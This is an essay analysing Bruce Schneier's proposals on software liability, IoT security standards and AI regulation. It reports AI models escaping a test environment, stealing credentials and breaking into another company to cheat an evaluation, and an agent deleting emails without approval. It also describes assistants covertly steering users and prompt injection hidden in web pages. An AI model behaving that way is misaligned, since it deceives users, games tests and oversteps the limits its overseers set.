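# Bruce Schneier's proposals for AI regulation and government oversight

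## Why does Schneier think the market cannot make technology safe?

Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues that companies sell insecure products because other people bear the harm, and that only law can make the companies responsible for it. He first made this argument about ordinary software in the early 2000s, and his proposals for regulating artificial intelligence rest on it. Schneier has worked on internet security since the mid-1990s. He wrote the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, founded the network-monitoring company Counterpane Internet Security in 1999, and has testified to the US Congress several times.

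### Externalities and two remedies

An externality is a cost of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. In *Testimony before the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Science, and Research and Development*, Schneier (2003) gave House members the textbook example of a factory that decides how much waste to dump in a river based on its own costs, without considering the health of the people downstream. He thought software worked the same way. The SQL Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in January 2003, caused worldwide losses estimated at tens of billions of dollars, while Microsoft, whose software contained the flaw, lost far less. A company that acts rationally and spends on security in proportion to its own losses will therefore spend too little.

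Schneier therefore proposes two remedies, liability and minimum security standards. Liability lets a company decide how much to spend on security but legally requires it to pay for harm its product or conduct causes. Minimum standards take away part of that decision by setting legal requirements that a product must meet before or while the company sells it, whether or not it has caused harm. In 2003 Schneier also mentioned taxes and social norms and said the choice of mechanism would depend on politics, but he recommended liability as the measure that would do the most.

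### The early case for software liability

A year earlier, in the April 2002 issue of his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier had proposed that legislatures or courts make software companies liable for security flaws, and make companies that hold customer data liable for mishandling it. He expected that no further law would be needed, because companies would insure themselves against the new risk and insurers would charge less to firms with better security, as they already did for warehouses with good locks and alarms. Insurers would also push the market towards standard practices that they could write policies around.

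Schneier used firewalls as evidence that costs change companies' behavior where exhortation fails. He wrote that companies bought firewalls because auditors started demanding them, and a company without one failed its audit. He added that most firms installed them too badly for them to do much good. The auditors' demand changed what companies bought, but many got only the appearance of security.

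Schneier (2004), in *Computer Security and Liability*, wanted the law to divide the cost of an attack among the software company, the person who wrote the attack tool, the attacker who used it, and the owner of the network that the attacker broke into. At the time, the network owner bore the whole cost. When Howard Schmidt, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, proposed holding individual developers personally accountable for their code, Schneier (2005) objected in *Sue Companies, Not Coders* that this would give angry users someone to blame but would not change the company's financial incentives.

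These early essays are loose about externalities. The people harmed by bad software in them are mostly its customers, whereas an externality, strictly defined, falls on someone outside the sale. *Information Security and Externalities* (Schneier, 2007) explains why customers generally cannot just buy something better. Some markets have a monopolist. In others, proprietary file formats lock customers in, or no competitor has made security a selling point. The average buyer also cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one with reassuring marketing. Better information could in principle fix some of these failures of competition and information, but it would not help people who never bought the product.

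In February 2005, *Regulation, Liability, and Computer Security* (Schneier, 2005) linked to an essay that argued for regulation instead of liability, by analogy with the high-pressure steam engines of the 1800s. In a passage that one of Schneier's readers quoted, the essay described designers who assumed that owners and operators would act rationally and capably, when operators had little training and had economic reasons to override the safety devices. The same reader noted that thousands of people died before regulation arrived. Liability is awkward in this respect because it takes effect only after somebody has been hurt. Another reader thought the analogy weak because nobody was sabotaging the boilers, and was told that the internet is a corrosive environment and a product sold for it should withstand corrosion. Schneier did not concede the point, noting that he had been arguing for liability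 for a couple of years, but he called the essay "Definitely worth thinking about some more." By October, in the essay on suing companies, he was naming both liability and regulation as solutions that work.

### The Dyn attack and the 2016 testimony

On 21 October 2016, an attack on the company Dyn took down Twitter, Pinterest, Reddit, PayPal and dozens of other websites for most of a day. Dyn helped run the directory that browsers use to find websites. The attackers used a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which they took over a large number of machines (a botnet) and had them all send traffic to Dyn to overwhelm it. The machines were things like webcams and digital video recorders, part of the Internet of Things, the industry's term for everyday objects with a computer and a network connection inside. In his testimony, Schneier put their number at "possibly millions". SC Media's *U.S.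 Dept. of IoT?* gave Dyn's own figure of 100,000, out of about 2 million devices that the Mirai malware or its predecessor had infected at some point. The lower figure hardly weakens his case, since it means that a twentieth of the infected devices was enough to cause the outage.

In *Testimony at the U.S. House of Representatives Joint Hearing*, Schneier (2016) told two House subcommittees on 16 November that companies design and build such devices cheaply offshore, then rebrand and resell them. The teams lack security expertise because the market will not pay for it. People keep these devices for years, replacing a home thermostat "approximately never", and cannot patch many of them.

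Schneier then explained why nobody fixes the cameras. The owner wanted nice features at a good price, and the camera still works well after it becomes part of a botnet. The seller has moved on to a newer model. The people harmed are Dyn and everyone who was trying to use Twitter that day. He called this "a form of invisible pollution". It was a much clearer example of an externality than those in his earlier essays, because Dyn had no part in the sale of the cameras.

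Schneier argued that the insecurity of connected devices, like pollution, called for regulation. The government could impose minimum security standards on manufacturers or make them liable, so that companies like Dyn could sue them. He thought either would work if Congress drafted it carefully. In 2003 he had put liability above every other measure, but now he listed standards first and did not rank the two. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Understanding the Role of Connected Devices in Recent Cyberattacks* (2017) records that, under questioning, he asked for standards that specify the result and let manufacturers choose the method. He also suggested a new federal agency.

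Schneier's last argument was more political than economic. He said a fatal disaster would force Congress to act in a hurry, much as the attacks of September 2001 had led a small-government administration to create the Department of Homeland Security. So the real choice was "between smarter government involvement and stupider government involvement". This forecast may persuade someone who doubts the economics, but it doesn't help tell a smart rule from a stupid one. *Security Experts Call For Regulation On IoT Cybersecurity* reported that when Representative Frank Pallone asked whether such regulation might stifle innovation, Schneier answered "Yes, it will", and said that society accepts this for technologies that carry catastrophic risk.

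### A camera maker's sums

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a manufacturer can secure a camera for $3. An unsecured camera will do an average of $10 of damage to strangers over its life, and a secured one will do $1. Spending $3 would prevent $9 of harm, so each unsecured camera causes a net loss of $6. The manufacturer still doesn't secure the camera, because buyers pay the same price for either kind and the manufacturer doesn't pay for the damage.

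| Rule in force | Maker's expected cost, unsecured | Maker's expected cost, secured | Maker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $3 | Unsecured |
| Liability, victims recover everything | $10 | $3 + $1 = $4 | Secured |
| Liability, victims recover a fifth | $2 | $3 + $0.20 = $3.20 | Unsecured |
| Minimum standard, fully enforced | Cannot sell | $3 | Secured |

Liability changes the maker's choice only if victims can collect damages. With these figures, they must recover more than a third of their losses, because the maker weighs a certain $3 cost against its share of the $9 of harm that security prevents. Dyn would have struggled to recover a third of its losses, because the attacker was unknown and the attack came from about 100,000 devices, many made by obscure companies abroad.

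With a standard, the victim doesn't have to make that search. But a standard needs a regulator that can catch cheats and knows which measures are worth their cost. If the rule required a $3 measure that prevented only $1 of harm, society would lose $2 on every camera sold.

### Do a few markets' rules improve products everywhere?

Representative Greg Walden, who chaired the hearing, objected that "the United States cannot regulate the world." Schneier answered that most of the cost of software is in development. Once security is required in a few large markets, a manufacturer that wants to sell there has to write a secure version and has no reason to maintain an insecure one for everybody else. He compared this with California's rules on car emissions, which affect cars across the United States.

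He repeated the prediction when California passed SB 327, a law on connected devices that bans default passwords. But in *We Need Stronger Cybersecurity Laws for the Internet of Things* (2018), he contrasted software with cars. Manufacturers tune engines to each country's environmental law, he argued, whereas it makes no sense to keep two versions of a program. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier use of cars, and it points to a weakness in the prediction, because companies do sell different versions of a product when doing so is cheap. Schneier himself expected companies to resume tracking everyone not protected by European privacy law as soon as they could reliably tell which users were.

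Several of the markets he had in mind now have security laws for connected devices. British rules in force since April 2024 ban universal default passwords and require manufacturers to publish how to report a security flaw and how long updates will last, according to the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Regulations* page. Australia's standards took effect on 4 March 2026, according to MinterEllison's *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices*. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn of an actively exploited flaw within 24 hours, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The remaining duties begin in December 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU publishes guidance on new cybersecurity rules for connected devices*. The US government has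 gone less far, with a 2020 federal law that sets minimum standards only for devices the government owns and controls, as *Cyber Value At Risk Model for IoT Ecosystems* (2025) describes.

The evidence on passwords fits the prediction. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026) examined six consumer devices and found no shared default password in any of them. It also cites a survey of 170 device manuals in which 4.7% documented a default password. Six devices is a tiny sample, manuals may leave things out, and neither figure can be compared with one from before the laws, so the low numbers may not be due to the laws. Old devices remain a problem, as Schneier warned they would. MinterEllison describes a botnet called Masjesu that still hijacks routers and cameras through unchanged default passwords and outdated software.

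Flaw reporting is a harder test, and the rules for it have spread unevenly. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (2026), based on the security firm Copper Horse's annual survey for the IoT Security Foundation, found that 136 of 491 manufacturers (27.7%) had a disclosure policy that also gave timelines for acknowledging and fixing reported flaws, according to IoT Insider. Major retailers did far better. John Moor, the foundation's managing director, counted nine of 15 at which more than 80% of the sampled popular manufacturers had a policy, and three British retailers at 100%, which he credited to the British law.

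Schneier was probably right about well-known brands that sell in many countries, and too hopeful about the rest. A manufacturer that sells nothing in Britain or the EU does not have to make a version that meets their rules, and its products can still join a botnet that attacks an American company. Commsrisk, reviewing the same survey, advised shoppers to stay wary on Amazon. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* reports that the consumer group Which? wants Britain to extend its law to online marketplaces. A disclosure policy is also about the cheapest duty a law could impose. If nearly three-quarters of manufacturers fall short on that one, costlier duties may be less likely to spread to other countries, particularly those that a company can limit to one country, such as a promise of long support. Rules may not bind companies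 even where they are law. *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices* (2025) notes that nobody had settled how to check compliance with the EU's security rules for wireless devices.

### Courts, voluntary standards and better-informed buyers

Some critics agree that the market fails but oppose regulation as the remedy. Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a House subcommittee in 2009 that insecure computers do harm third parties and that courts should deal with it. He argued that regulators have to guess how a technology will develop, take decades to update their rules and end up serving the industries they oversee, while a company that must pay for the harm it causes will use the latest knowledge to prevent it. Schneier had made a similar argument in 2002. Harper admitted that few people have the forensic skill to prove who caused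 a digital harm, which is the main difficulty with relying on courts. He replied that liability works more through the incentives it creates than through lawsuits won. But the incentive is only as strong as the chance of losing a lawsuit, which is small for a maker of cheap cameras. Schneier complained in 2018 that courts had traditionally not held software makers liable at all.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2009), a free-market think tank, preferred contracts to political mandates because it considered them more adaptable. Contracts can divide losses between a software company and its customer, but they don't cover Dyn's losses, because Dyn had no contract with the people whose cameras were used to attack it.

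At the 2016 hearing, Dale Drew, the chief security officer of the telecoms company Level 3, wanted to start with industry standards and hold off on regulation. His company already pressed its suppliers to meet such standards because a flaw in its network would cost it money. He agreed that consumers have no such incentive, but hoped that a seal of approval would guide them. The Federal Communications Commission introduced a voluntary label for connected devices in March 2024, Professional Security notes. A label may help buyers who worry about a stranger watching through their baby monitor. But Schneier had told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that, for the botnet problem, the sticker would have to advertise a 30 percent smaller chance of bothering strangers for an extra $20, and said, "I am not sure I am going to get a lot of sales."

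## What would he require of AI companies?

Schneier wants the law to make AI companies reveal how they build and use their systems, meet safety and security standards, limit how far they spy on and manipulate people, and pay for the harm they cause. In 2023 and 2024 he also wanted a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation like a doctor's or lawyer's to act in the client's best interest. He fears that an AI assistant will harm its own user, who may never find out, whereas an insecure camera mostly harms strangers. His argument about AI therefore depends less on externalities and more on what customers cannot see.

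### From trust to regulation

Schneier posted *AI and Trust* on his blog in December 2023, then published a shorter version in April 2024 and a revised one in June 2025. All three start from two meanings of "trust". Interpersonal trust is reliance on a known person's character and intentions. Social trust is reliance on the predictable behavior of strangers and organizations, which laws and security technologies produce. Asking a friend to carry a package across town takes interpersonal trust. Paying the post office to deliver it takes social trust, the only kind that can support a global delivery company.

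Schneier admits that social trust has drawbacks, because rules that work for millions of people mostly ignore context and can build in prejudice. He counts bank loans as progress, since a borrower no longer needs to know a banker. A reader, Matthias U, commented under the post that a borrower the algorithm turns down now has nobody to appeal to.

Schneier then argues that people mistake services for friends. Companies encourage the mistake with mascots and chatty social media accounts. He expects AI to make it much worse, because an assistant talks like a person and needs to know almost everything about its user to be useful. Companies will exploit this, he says, because they already make their money online by watching and steering people. He uses the term "double agent" for a service that appears to work for its user but secretly serves its corporate owner. A chatbot can hide its owner's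 interests better than a page of search results can. He adds that a chatbot's human manner is a design choice, and that a company could make an assistant feel more like a search engine.

His last premise is that creating social trust is the government's job. Contract law and health codes let people eat in restaurants and board planes without checking on the cook or the pilot. He argues that the market won't provide the same assurance for AI because surveillance and manipulation are too profitable.

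Schneier cites no studies showing that people will treat assistants as friends, but his argument can hold without that premise. A traveler who thinks of a chatbot as a tool still loses money if it recommends a bad hotel for a hidden commission. The argument does require that users can't detect the betrayal. Schneier grants in the 2023 text that reputation, like law, restrains companies, and a company's reputation suffers only if its customers find out.

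Schneier thinks the law should bind the people and companies that build, train and control AI, and that the EU has made the mistake of regulating the AI instead. He wrote that "AIs are not people; they don't have agency," a claim that is harder to defend now. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), recounts that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026, stole credentials and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation. But Schneier's rule doesn't depend on AIs lacking agency. He would hold the company responsible whether a human, an AI or both together caused the action, much as the law can make an owner pay for what a dog does.

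### What each rule would oblige a company to do

Transparency laws would make a company reveal when it uses AI, how it trained the system and what biases the system has. Schneier doesn't say how much detail he wants or who should receive it. A borrower could use a notice that a machine had rejected her application but could do little with a description of the training data, which might be more useful to a regulator or researcher. The laws would also have to require companies to test for bias, since a company can't report a bias it never looked for.

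Safety laws would govern when and how an AI may affect the world, so a company would have to meet conditions before its system could send money or drive a robot. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a security researcher at Meta who told her AI agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but the agent deleted them without waiting. A safety rule could require developers to build an approval step that the agent cannot skip. The Stanford brief would require consent only for certain high-stakes actions, because an agent that has to ask about everything would not serve its purpose.

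The June 2025 version of *AI and Trust* calls for laws on how much AI systems can spy on people and when they can manipulate them. Unlike a transparency law, these laws would forbid some data collection and manipulation even if the company disclosed both. The words "how much" and "when" suggest that Schneier would allow some of each, but he doesn't say what the limits should be.

The same version includes minimum security standards for the computers that run AI and for any AI that interacts with the outside world. Schneier's main concern is integrity, meaning that data and software are correct and stay correct. In a prompt-injection attack, for example, somebody hides a command in a web page or an email, and an AI that reads it follows the command because it can't tell data from instructions. This makes the standard harder to write than the ones for cameras. Manufacturers already know how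 to comply with a law against default passwords, but Schneier says that integrity needs fundamental research. Until that research succeeds, a standard could require partial measures, such as limits on which accounts an agent can reach, or it could keep some agents off the market.

All these laws would need penalties large enough to change what companies do, and some means of noticing when they break the rules.

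### Liability for what an AI says and does

Schneier made his fullest case for AI liability in *AI and Liability* (2026), written with Nathan Sanders. They argued that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. In their view, a company that is liable for the errors of a person it hires to write summaries should also be liable for an AI's errors. Otherwise, avoiding liability would give companies a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with software.

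Courts have begun to agree. Air Canada refused to honor a discount its chatbot had promised and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but it lost. In 2026 a Munich court ruled against Google over the AI summaries above its search results. According to Oxford Law Blogs, a summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. German law usually makes a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of a clear infringement. The court held Google directly liable because the summary made assertions that appeared in none of the pages it cited. The order is an interim injunction, so this theory of liability may not last.

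To show the stakes, Schneier and Sanders multiplied Google's 5 trillion searches a year by an error rate of about 10% and got 16,000 false summaries a second. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the real number is probably lower. They say most such errors are harmless, but the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google because its summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

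The essay also acknowledges that liability could make many current uses of AI agents unprofitable. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* points out that Google could remove its summaries in Germany, while a chatbot company has little to sell except generated answers and might leave the country. Schneier's reasoning about software implies that a service that can't pay for the harm it does should shrink. But if a free medical chatbot helped thousands of people and misled ten, its company would have to compensate those ten without earning anything from the people it helped, so full liability could close a service that does more good than harm.

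### The fiduciary duty in three versions

The versions of *AI and Trust* all call for transparency laws, safety laws, penalties and public AI, meaning models that public or non-profit bodies build for everyone, but they differ on fiduciary duty. In December 2023 Schneier called for data fiduciaries, companies legally bound to act in the interests of the people whose data they hold. He compared them with doctors, lawyers and accountants, who take on extra legal responsibilities because they need unusual access to their clients' lives. The April 2024 version applied the duty to the AI assistant instead of the data, "or rather, the company that controls it". This demand is broader because a company could protect someone's data perfectly and still give them self-serving advice.

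The June 2025 version omits the fiduciary duty without explanation. It adds the security standards and the laws against double agents. The 2023 text already said that government could limit surveillance capitalism, but its list of needed laws included none for that purpose.

Schneier does not bring back the fiduciary duty in two later essays, but he does not reject it either, so he may still favor it. *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025) proposes a technical remedy, keeping people's personal data in a store separate from the AI systems that use it. Users could see what an assistant knew about them, correct it, and withdraw access. Schneier works on such a system at the company Inrupt, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (2026), written for an MIT Press round table, lists ways to make AI serve people. The first is making AI companies "liable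 for the effects of their products and services", followed by breaking up technology monopolies, taxing and regulating the industry, and building public AI. He doubts that much will happen while money controls politics.

In *AI and Trust*, Schneier wanted AI assistants to be their users' agents, but *AI and Liability* treats them as agents of whoever deploys them. He and Sanders ask whether Visa, which is building shopping assistants with OpenAI, will take responsibility when one buys something the customer didn't want. If the assistant is Visa's agent, Visa has to answer for the purchase, but the assistant also owes its loyalty to Visa rather than to the shopper. Liability as Schneier now describes it would therefore compensate the shopper for some mistakes without guaranteeing that the assistant will put her interests first.

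### A hotel that pays for the recommendation

Schneier's example of a double agent is a chatbot that recommends a hotel because the hotel pays the chatbot's maker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a traveler asks for a room near the station. The Grand costs $180 a night and pays the maker $25 per booking. The Plaza costs $150, has better reviews and pays the maker nothing. The chatbot recommends the Grand, and the traveler unknowingly pays $30 more a night.

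| What the assistant does | Transparency | Liability | Fiduciary duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the Grand for the commission and says nothing false | Catches it only if the maker must disclose the payment | Probably misses it | Catches it |
| Also claims, falsely, that the Grand is the cheapest | Misses the false claim | Catches it | Catches it |
| Takes no commission but books a hotel that has closed | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it only if the maker was careless |

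A general statement about training and bias would not help much if a traveler asked an AI agent to find her a hotel. Even a label reading "this hotel pays us" wouldn't tell her about the hotels the agent left out. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only for people who have alternatives and the time and skill to judge what is disclosed. People who use an agent may never see the alternatives it passed over.

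Liability works best when an assistant gives false information, as Air Canada's chatbot and Google's summary did, and is much weaker against a bad recommendation that contains no false statements. Even if the law let the traveler claim her $30, she would have to discover the loss and think it worth pursuing. If one such booking in 200 were discovered, the maker would pay an average of 15 cents in compensation for each $25 commission. At that rate, a penalty would have to exceed $5,000 for each booking investigators caught to make steering unprofitable.

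A fiduciary duty addresses the conflict of interest itself. Under the Stanford brief's version, the maker would have to disclose the commission and could not steer the traveler in a way that materially hurt her interests. It also could not reuse her data for advertising without informed consent. A lawyer who trades stocks on a client's information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing, and the brief proposes the same principle for AI companies. The duty doesn't expose a secret payment, however, so private lawsuits would probably not be enough, according to the brief.

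Schneier's 2025 proposal could also cover the hotel example, if lawmakers used it to ban paid steering. With a specific ban, companies know in advance what they may not do, but a fiduciary duty covers betrayals that nobody thought to ban. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, explain that no contract can list everything an agent should do for its client, so the law sets broad duties of loyalty and care and lets courts judge the conduct afterwards. The 2025 proposal loses that breadth, which is worth having for assistants that will do many different things.

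### Can a company be loyal to both users and shareholders?

The idea of a data fiduciary owes much to Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor who calls such companies "information fiduciaries". Its best-known critics are Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) agreed with Balkin that the big platforms needed regulating but doubted that a fiduciary duty to users was the way to do it. Facebook's directors already owe a fiduciary duty to shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. A less addictive site, for example, would earn less from advertising. Khan and Pozen thought that either corporate law would have to change or the new duty would shrink until it no longer threatened profits.

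Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, answered that the duty is fully consistent with what managers owe shareholders, and that it would nevertheless transform existing business models. Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, explained how both claims could be true. Directors owe a duty to the corporation and its shareholders, while the corporation itself would owe the new duty to its users. Delaware law, under which the big technology companies are incorporated, requires directors to seek profit within the law, and directors who deliberately make a company break its legal obligations can be liable themselves. Tuch notes that this arrangement already exists in finance, where Goldman Sachs often acts as a fiduciary for customers while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders.

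Tuch seems right about the law, but the economic worry remains. Directors who must obey a duty can still read it as narrowly as courts allow, and a company that depends on advertising has a strong incentive to do so. Tuch concedes that strict duties might cut off some sources of income, and that supporters need to specify more exactly what the duties would require.

Some of the critics' other points apply better to Facebook than to AI assistants. Khan and Pozen objected in *Symposium*, a summary of their essay, that Facebook gives its users no expert, individual advice and doesn't need their private data to connect them with friends. An assistant that plans someone's finances does give such advice and needs private data to do it, which is why Schneier compared it with a doctor in 2024. Khan and Pozen also feared that fiduciary rules would displace bolder reforms, such as breaking companies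 up. Balkin replied that antitrust law has to advance alongside those rules, and Schneier's November 2026 list also includes breakups.

The EU's Data Governance Act, which Benthall and Shekman cite, already requires certain companies that pass on people's data to act in those people's best interests. Those companies do far less than a general assistant does, so the Act shows that legislators can write such a duty, but not that it would work for AI.

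### Who answers when several companies are involved?

Liability and fiduciary duty need a responsible party, and an AI product may have several. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosting companies, application developers and users all shape what an agent does, which makes it hard to prove who caused a harm. The law of agency assumes one agent acting for one principal. Suppose the traveler used a travel company's app, which ran on another company's model, and the Grand had hidden a command in its web page telling AI systems to recommend it. All three companies contributed to the bad booking.

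Schneier would hold the deployer responsible, so the traveler would at least know whom to sue. The travel company could then try to recover its losses from the others. This is simpler for victims than his 2004 proposal, under which the law would have divided the cost of an attack among everyone who contributed to it. But making the deployer responsible could be hard on a small travel company that can't inspect the model it rents. It also gives odd results for people who run an open-source agent on their own computers, because they would be responsible for it as its deployers.

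Supporters of fiduciary duty disagree about who should owe it and whether courts can impose it without a new law. *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks 2026) places the duty on the deployer, limited to the tasks the system took on, and would not let companies disclaim it in their terms of service. Marks thinks judges can impose the duty now. Genasci Smith and colleagues would also bind the developer of the underlying model, and think this needs legislation or regulation, because agency law requires a principal to control the agent directly and users don't control these companies.

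Enforcing a clear rule about who is responsible also requires evidence of which company was behind an agent. According to the Stanford brief, an agent currently logs in with its user's credentials, so it looks like the user to a bank or a shop. No record connects a harmful action to the company behind the agent. The brief proposes digital identifiers that would show whom an agent acts for, which company controls it and what the user has authorized it to do.

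## Who would enforce the rules, and does the United States need a new agency?

Schneier thinks the United States needs a new federal agency for computer technology, because existing agencies each oversee one kind of product and all of those products now contain computers. He proposed such an agency at least four times between 2016 and 2023, first for connected devices and then for AI. He gave it a different job each time and did not specify most of its legal powers. He also wants public bodies to build AI models, and he wants technology monopolies broken up.

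### One technology and many agencies

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and other agencies regulate cars and telephones. Schneier (2017) argued in *Click Here to Kill Everyone*, an essay first published in *New York Magazine*, that computers do not fit this arrangement. A smartphone app could already log its owner's health, control a home's energy use and exchange data with a car, which put it under at least four agencies. The agency responsible for personal data depended on how the data was used. The Federal Election Commission was in charge if a campaign used it to influence a voter, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was in charge if a company used the same data to influence a customer.

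A flaw in one kind of product can also damage another, and an agency responsible only for the first has little reason to study that damage. According to the US Congress transcript of the 2016 hearing on the Dyn attack, Schneier said that a month and a half earlier, people would have denied that a webcam flaw could affect Twitter. Representative Jerry McNerney asked whether the government could set minimum security standards and have each agency add requirements for its own sector. Schneier thought it could not, "because devices do multiple things."

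The argument suits AI assistants better than it suited cameras, because a camera does roughly one job, while a single AI model can book a hotel, explain a medical scan and write software for a car. Somebody therefore has to look at issues that span several agencies. That doesn't mean one agency should hold all the powers, and Schneier himself has wavered on this.

### Four versions of the agency

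At a House hearing in 2016, Representative Anna Eshoo asked the witnesses what they would write into a national infrastructure bill, and Schneier answered, "I actually think we need a new agency." He said the rules could not differ depending on whether a computer had wheels or propellers, made phone calls, or was inside someone's body. He did not say what enforcement powers the agency would have. Eshoo doubted that the majority in Congress wanted new agencies, and Greg Walden, the chairman, added, "For every one we create, we delete two." Eshoo's own bill would have left the standards to an existing agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

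Two months later, in the magazine essay, Schneier suggested "maybe a Department of Technology Policy." Its main task would be to gather expertise that the existing agencies lacked, though regulating would often be a big part of its work. He wanted the government to require companies to test and patch their products, collect less data, let customers take their data elsewhere, and build devices that still partly work when disconnected. He didn't say which of these rules the department would write, how it would punish a company that broke them, or what the FAA and the other agencies would give up. As models he named the US Digital Service and 18F, two federal offices that had recruited technologists from outside government. Both built digital services and didn't regulate, so they are better models for hiring than for enforcement.

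He sounded firmer soon afterwards at the RSA security conference. The Parallax's *Time for a Department of the Internet of Things?* reported that he called for "a new regulatory agency" to oversee security standards for connected devices. In another session, Allan Friedman, a Commerce Department official, said the market would solve problems such as unpatched software and that he expected preliminary designs for a security label by early summer. The Federal Communications Commission did not introduce its label until 2024.

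In his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, Schneier proposed something weaker, a National Cyber Office. According to *Takeaways from Bruce Schneier's New Book*, it would give advice, direct research, convene meetings and set policy priorities, without regulatory power, "at least not initially". *The Security Book Everyone in Government Must Read in 2019* (2018) describes a stronger office that would also hold other agencies accountable and manage government-wide efforts such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. But the office could hold an agency such as the FAA accountable only if Congress or the president gave it that authority, and neither account mentions such a power or specifies when the office would start to regulate. Under either description, the office would have had no direct power over a camera maker.

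Schneier proposed an agency for AI in September 2023, in a podcast from the Harvard Kennedy School (2023). He said that AI and robotics would change society as much as trains, radio and nuclear power had, each of which led to a new agency. This one would house expertise, run a public AI model and work out regulations faster than Congress can. His proposal thus again included the power to regulate, but he didn't mention licenses, penalties or a budget. He didn't expect any of this to happen soon.

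An AI regulator that also ran a public model would have a conflict of interest, because it would write rules for its own competitors. The Atomic Energy Commission, one of Schneier's favorite precedents, had a similar problem. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics said it was too easy on the industry. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI agency could avoid the conflict if another body ran the public model.

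### Would a new agency do better than the existing ones?

Three of the objections below were replies to Schneier: an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, a post on a cryptography mailing list and a post on a Stanford website. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter control of the industry, wrote about AI regulators in general.

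Reason's *Why We Don't Need a Department of Technology Policy* responded to Schneier's 2017 essay by arguing that government had caused part of the problem, because copyright and anti-hacking laws penalize researchers who test products for flaws. Schneier makes the same complaint about copyright law, so the two sides could agree to amend that law first. *Reason* also accused him of comparing a flawed market with an ideal government, a mistake that the economist Harold Demsetz called the "Nirvana fallacy". Real agencies make mistakes and hardly ever close, and the one Schneier proposed would be involved in most of daily life.

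The charge is a little unfair, since Schneier's essay admits that an agency might regulate too much, or might serve the industry and regulate too little. He argues from history. On The Cyberlaw Podcast's *Click Here to Kill Everybody* in September 2018, he said he had looked at cars, planes, drugs, food, workplaces and several more, and could not find one industry in the past century that had improved safety and security until somebody forced it to. That counts against the voluntary standards and audits that *Reason* prefers, but less against courts, which *Reason* also suggests. Schneier's own example of a rule that led companies to innovate in security was the government making credit card companies, not their customers, liable for fraud, and that did not depend on a new agency. He has no real answer on entrenchment, though Congress could give the agency an expiry date.

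In the mailing-list post *Schneier's Internet Security Agency* (2017), Ian G objected that nobody knew what Schneier's proposed agency should do. Regulators of cars and airplanes had crash tests and careful design to enforce. Without a known solution, Ian G argued, the agency would ask for more money each year, blame others for its failures and eventually impose whatever the biggest lobbyist was selling. As a test, Ian G proposed putting independently chosen experts in a room to see whether they agreed on a solution.

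At the 2016 hearing, McNerney raised a similar question when he asked the three witnesses whether one set of security standards could cover all connected devices. Dale Drew of Level 3 said yes, while Schneier and Kevin Fu, a computer scientist, said no. When McNerney asked about adding standards sector by sector, Drew said "absolutely", Schneier said no and Fu said it depended. Schneier had rejected both approaches, so it is hard to tell what his central rules would have looked like. Perhaps he wanted one agency to write several sets of rules, sorted by risk.

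Even so, Ian G overstated his objection when he applied it to cameras, because everyone at the hearing knew that default passwords were a bad idea. The objection is stronger for AI, because Schneier says that keeping an AI's data and instructions uncorrupted needs fundamental research, and a regulator cannot require companies to use methods that don't exist yet. Until that research is done, an office that directs research, like the one in the 2018 book, would be more suitable than one that mainly enforces rules.

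A post on the Stanford Law School site disputed the 2018 book on different grounds. Its author, who had once discussed cybersecurity with Schneier on Minnesota Public Radio, thought the FTC was doing "a pretty good job" by building something like a common law case by case. But he or she mainly argued that relying on government at all is shortsighted, and that AI tools should help buyers judge the security of what they buy. Such tools would do little about botnets, which harm people other than the buyer, but could do more about AI assistants that harm their own users.

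The FTC can act against "unfair" or "deceptive" practices, and taking a secret commission for recommending a hotel might well count as one. But its penalties may be too weak. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2024 that, for the largest companies, penalties from agencies like the FTC are little more than a budgeted expense. Congress could raise the penalties without creating a new agency.

The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023) uses Schneier's main reason for a new agency, the need for expertise, to argue against one. Congress creates an agency to concentrate a particular expertise, and the article concedes that AI has a common core of technical knowledge. But it argues that the hard judgments concern AI's uses, and that dozens of agencies already have the expertise for those. The car and drug regulators, for example, can recall unsafe products.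 The article also argues that an agency with authority over every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and become a "shadow legislator".

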